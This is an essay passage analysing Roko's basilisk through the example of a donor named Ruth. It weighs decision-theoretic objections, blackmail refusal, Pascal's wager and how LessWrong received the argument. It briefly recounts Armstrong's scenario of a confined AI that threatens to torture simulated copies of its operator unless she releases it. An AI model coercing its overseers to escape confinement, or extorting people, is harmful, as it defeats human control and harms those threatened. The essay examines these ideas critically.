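The first objection wouldn't apply to a system with goals nobody intended, because its builders wouldn't have chosen its policy. But people who expected such a system would have even more reason to stop the project, and Ruth would know less about what the system wanted from her.

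### What the system must know, and what Ruth must know

If Ruth were still alive when the system was built, it could punish her without understanding her mind. A message showing that she had heard of it and a bank statement showing no donation would be enough. The punishment might be unjust, but the system could still carry it out with records this crude.

The system would need a detailed simulation only if Ruth had died and it wanted to recreate her, or if it wanted a living person to doubt whether she was the original. Ruth's archive is too thin to recreate her with any confidence. Stuart Armstrong had described a threat of the second kind on LessWrong in February 2010. An AI confined to a computer tells its operator that it will torture simulated copies of her unless she releases it, and that she may be one of the copies. RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, points out that Roko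 didn't use this idea. The threat would work only if the copies had experiences like the operator's.

The threat can influence Ruth only if, in 2026, she predicts the system and her prediction depends on what the system will really do. Even a perfect simulation of her wouldn't meet that condition. Alice could run the code of Bobble's assistant before trusting it with her savings, but Ruth has only a blog post about a system that doesn't exist yet.

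Yudkowsky made this objection in 2014. A blackmailer would most like its victim to believe the threat without having to spend anything on carrying it out. Let G be the value of Ruth's help to the system and C the cost of punishing her. She helps with probability h if the system really would punish her, and with probability k if it is bluffing. The two policies are worth:

Real threat: h × G − (1 − h) × C

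Bluff: k × G

The real threat is better for the system only if

(h − k) × G > (1 − h) × C

If Ruth can't tell a real threat from a bluff, h and k are equal and the left side is zero. The system then does better by bluffing, provided that punishing her has some downside for it and she might refuse. Yudkowsky thought that nobody, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

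The formula also shows how a defender could respond. If Ruth's help were worth a million times the resources needed to punish her, and she had a 10 percent chance of helping, h would have to exceed k by only about one in a million. Defenders add that the system could use even fewer resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible worlds. But h would still have to exceed k, and Ruth reads the same post and has the same worries in 2026 whether or not the system will punish her.

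Her prediction could still depend on the system's decision if she and the system reasoned the same way. Recent defenders on LessWrong say she needs to reproduce only the small part of its reasoning that determines whether it punishes her. Anyone who can multiply can predict a supercomputer's answer to a simple multiplication problem without knowing anything else about the machine, and the argument for punishment is short enough for a human to follow.

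This is the best reply to Yudkowsky, but deciding whether to punish someone isn't like multiplication. The decision depends on the system's goals, its other uses for its resources, what it expects from rivals, and arguments that no human has thought of. If Ruth assumes that the system will stop at the argument she has read, she is predicting a system she has imagined. She can't rule out that the system could rationally discard this reasoning, and one defender accepts that, in that case, a human who relied on it would have been mistaken about what the system would do.

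### Why punish a finished act?

A system that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to carry out the threat, since punishing people in 2126 can't cause a donation in 2026. A kidnapper may carry out a threat so that later victims will believe him, but once the system exists, it no longer needs to persuade anybody to create it.

Roko wrote that the system might have "precommitted" to punishing people. It is hard for a system to do that before it exists, and forming the intention later is also hard. In a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, and you may change your mind. Since you can see that you will then have no reason to drink, it is hard to form the intention.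 Similarly, the system would have no causal reason to punish Ruth when the time came.

Logical decision theories are more likely to give the system a reason to carry out the threat. If Ruth predicts the system accurately, her prediction and its decision come from the same reasoning, like two calculators' answers to the same sum. So if the system decides to punish refusers, Ruth will have expected it to, and that might have made her comply. The system can therefore treat its decision as if it also settled her prediction, though nothing travels back in time.

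Defenders of these theories say that the same reasoning tells Ruth to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can predict her victim and makes a threat only if she expects it to work. The victim compares a way of deciding that leads her to pay with one that leads her to refuse. If she would refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and leaves her alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim should refuse even after the blackmail letter arrives, although refusing at that point will hurt her.

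### Does refusing work?

Suppose a blackmailer demands $500 and threatens to do $50,000 of damage. Someone who always pays loses $500 each time the blackmailer finds her, while someone who always refuses loses $50,000 only when the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. Refusing is cheaper on average if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than 1 percent of the time. If the threatened damage were $50 million, the mistake would have to be rarer than one in 100,000.

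Refusal protects people best against a blackmailer who predicts them well. A system that couldn't tell people apart might threaten everyone, including those who would refuse. If 1,000 people knew about the system and 50 of them would pay, a general threat would gain it 50 donations and commit it to 950 punishments. A more accurate system would threaten only the 50 and wouldn't have to punish the rest. Both systems would still have to overcome the problem that the 50 couldn't know whether the threat they imagined was a bluff.

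Refusal also works only if the blackmailer cares whether its threats succeed, so it fails against one that punishes people out of anger. Another blackmailer might commit to ignoring refusals before its victims could commit to refusing, which would make blackmail a race to commit first. Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents can avoid such races, and gives an example in which two people can split $10 only if they agree on the shares. He considers $5 each fair, but the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than 5/6 × $6, or $5, on average, so the other person gains nothing by making it. If the fair payment to a blackmailer is zero, the same approach means always refusing.

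Someone who decides to ignore Roko's argument might worry that she decided too late. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who uses a copy of an AI agent's original code to predict whether the agent will pay. The agent then has a chance to rewrite itself to always refuse. A causal reasoner sees no benefit in this, because rewriting itself now can't affect a prediction based on the old code. But the copy will consider the same change and reach the same conclusion, so under a logical decision theory the agent should make the change. By that reasoning, the person isn't too late even if she read the argument years before deciding to ignore it, because an accurate model of her earlier self would predict that decision.

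Nobody has proved that refusing blackmail is the right policy in general. In 2010, Yudkowsky called it obvious that people should accept beneficial trades and ignore blackmail, but he said a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory. Logical decision theories still lack a complete formal statement, and no one has shown exactly when their followers would be open to blackmail. Blackmail is also hard to define. A system that rewards everyone who helped it treats the others worse, and whether that counts as a threat depends on what they could have expected otherwise. Ruth doesn't need a general proof, though, because she has no good evidence that refusing this fund would lead to punishment.

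### Who would suffer

If Ruth is dead, the system can punish only a reconstruction of her, and philosophers disagree about whether even an accurate one would be her. Someone who thinks it would be a different person has less reason to fear for herself.

A threat can work without targeting the person it is meant to influence. The LessWrong user Mitchell Porter made up an AI called Egbert, which will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Tom and Egbert never meet, but Tom happens to imagine Egbert and Egbert happens to simulate someone like Tom. Tom could care about what happens to the puppies without believing that it would happen to him. The example also shows that such threats are arbitrary, since Tom could as easily have imagined an AI that would torture puppies if he did buy the books.

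### Rivals and Pascal's wager

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to live as if God exists. If God exists, the believer gains heaven, and if not, she has lost only limited time and effort. The usual reply is that many gods are possible, and one of them might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, by the anthropologist Beth Singler, compares Pascal's wager with Roko's argument and treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion.

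Roko's argument has the same problem. Suppose system A would punish people who didn't help create it, and system B would punish people who helped A.

| | If A exists | If B exists |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives to A's creators | A spares her | B punishes her |
| Ruth refuses | A punishes her | B spares her |

If the punishments are equally bad, giving makes her safer only if A is more likely than B. System B could have good reasons for its policy. It might be competing with A, or it might want to make extortion unprofitable by penalising people who give in. System A would also have to consider that it might be inside a test that something more powerful is running to see how it treats people at its mercy. In 2020, Roko wrote that his argument fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager.

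Defenders reply that A is more natural and that more people have thought of it. But its popularity among humans is weak evidence of which system people will build or what it will want. Defenders also suggest that future systems might cooperate in extorting humans instead of cancelling out each other's threats. But the systems would then have to want the same thing from people like Ruth, and helping to create one of them may make another less likely.

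The probabilities are unlikely to cancel exactly. Suppose Ruth thought A had a two in a trillion chance of happening and B a one in a trillion chance, and would pay $1,000 trillion to avoid either punishment if she had the money. The difference between the two probabilities would be worth $1,000 to her, so she should give the $500. But she has no evidence that A is more likely than B, and swapping her two guesses would reverse the conclusion.

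Philosophers call this kind of problem *Pascal's mugging*. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. If the AI sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is credible, it gives in. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own goals to protect itself from such threats. There is no agreed rule for dealing with tiny probabilities of enormous harm, but a person who bases her decisions on them will have to obey whoever describes the worst punishment.

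The argument needs every one of its premises, so critics can disagree about which is weakest and all be right that it fails. One recent defender finds it suspicious that LessWrong users agree that the argument fails but disagree about why, but their disagreement isn't much of a defence.

### How people received the argument

According to Bensinger, Roko thought that a system built to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes might use threats, and concluded that nobody should build one that could. Many accounts say instead that Roko was trying to frighten people into donating, but Bensinger found that websites describing the argument as a fundraising tool never gave an example of anyone using it that way. Roko's post did propose a way for worried donors to escape punishment. They could buy a lottery ticket and resolve to donate any winnings, since on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum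 mechanics they would win in some branch of the universe.

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, called Roko an idiot and banned the subject. Many people took this as evidence that he believed the argument. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had been shocked that anyone who thought they had found a dangerous idea would publish it, and he feared that some unknown variant might work. Roko had reported that one person connected with the institute had nightmares about the possibility, and Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had psychologically harmed some readers.

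The ban lasted until October 2015 and drew attention to the argument. It also removed the discussions in which users had explained the argument's flaws, so anxious readers had trouble finding rebuttals. RationalWiki's editors wrote their own article after distressed readers emailed them for help. Yudkowsky later called removing the post a huge mistake.

In 2014, the online magazine *Slate* described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the argument. A 2016 survey of the site's current and former readers included a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the argument. RationalWiki reproduces the survey's results.

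| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,275 | 79.4% |
| Yes, but only because I worry about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Yes | 142 | 8.8% |

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent all readers. The survey also measured anxiety rather than belief, and people can feel anxious about an argument they have rejected. RationalWiki suggests that anyone in that position spend time with people outside these debates, and notes that therapists often help people with fears they already consider unreasonable.

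### Judgement without a threat

A future system might judge past people without trying to influence them. Its judgement wouldn't depend on whether they had predicted it, so the objections about bluffing and blackmail wouldn't apply.

A future system might have reason to study the past, as historians do. It could report that Ruth probably distrusted the charity, give the probability, and list the other explanations it couldn't rule out. It wouldn't need to punish anyone for this to be useful, but a mistake could still damage Ruth's reputation or upset her great-grandchildren.

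A future system might also reward people who had helped with something valuable. One ordinary causal reason is that people deciding whether to fund research may be more willing if they see that earlier donors received something. Reward could require weaker evidence than blame. If rewarding the wrong person is only as bad as overlooking a deserving one, any probability above 50 percent that the person deserves it is enough. But Ruth shouldn't give $500 in the hope of a reward in 2126, because a system that already exists can save money by not paying her.

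Restitution would require evidence of who lost what, but less evidence of motive than punishment would. If the fund had defrauded its donors, the system could use payment records to compensate their descendants without deciding whether the director was greedy or incompetent. Ruth's refusal wouldn't support a similar claim against her family unless she had owed the fund the money.

A system could also punish people because it thought they deserved it. Refusing to give in to threats would offer no protection, since such a system wouldn't care whether its punishments changed anyone's behaviour. Having read Roko's post would matter only as evidence of what a person knew. People can reduce this risk by carefully choosing the values they build into powerful systems, and the system would still have to show that its targets had done something wrong.

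It would be hard to blame Ruth for a future AI's late arrival. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross points out that if a superintelligent AI arises from earlier systems repeatedly improving themselves, people living now have only a remote part in creating it. He compares blaming them for its delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. Ruth's part would be even smaller, since she only declined to send $500 to a fund she had no duty to support.
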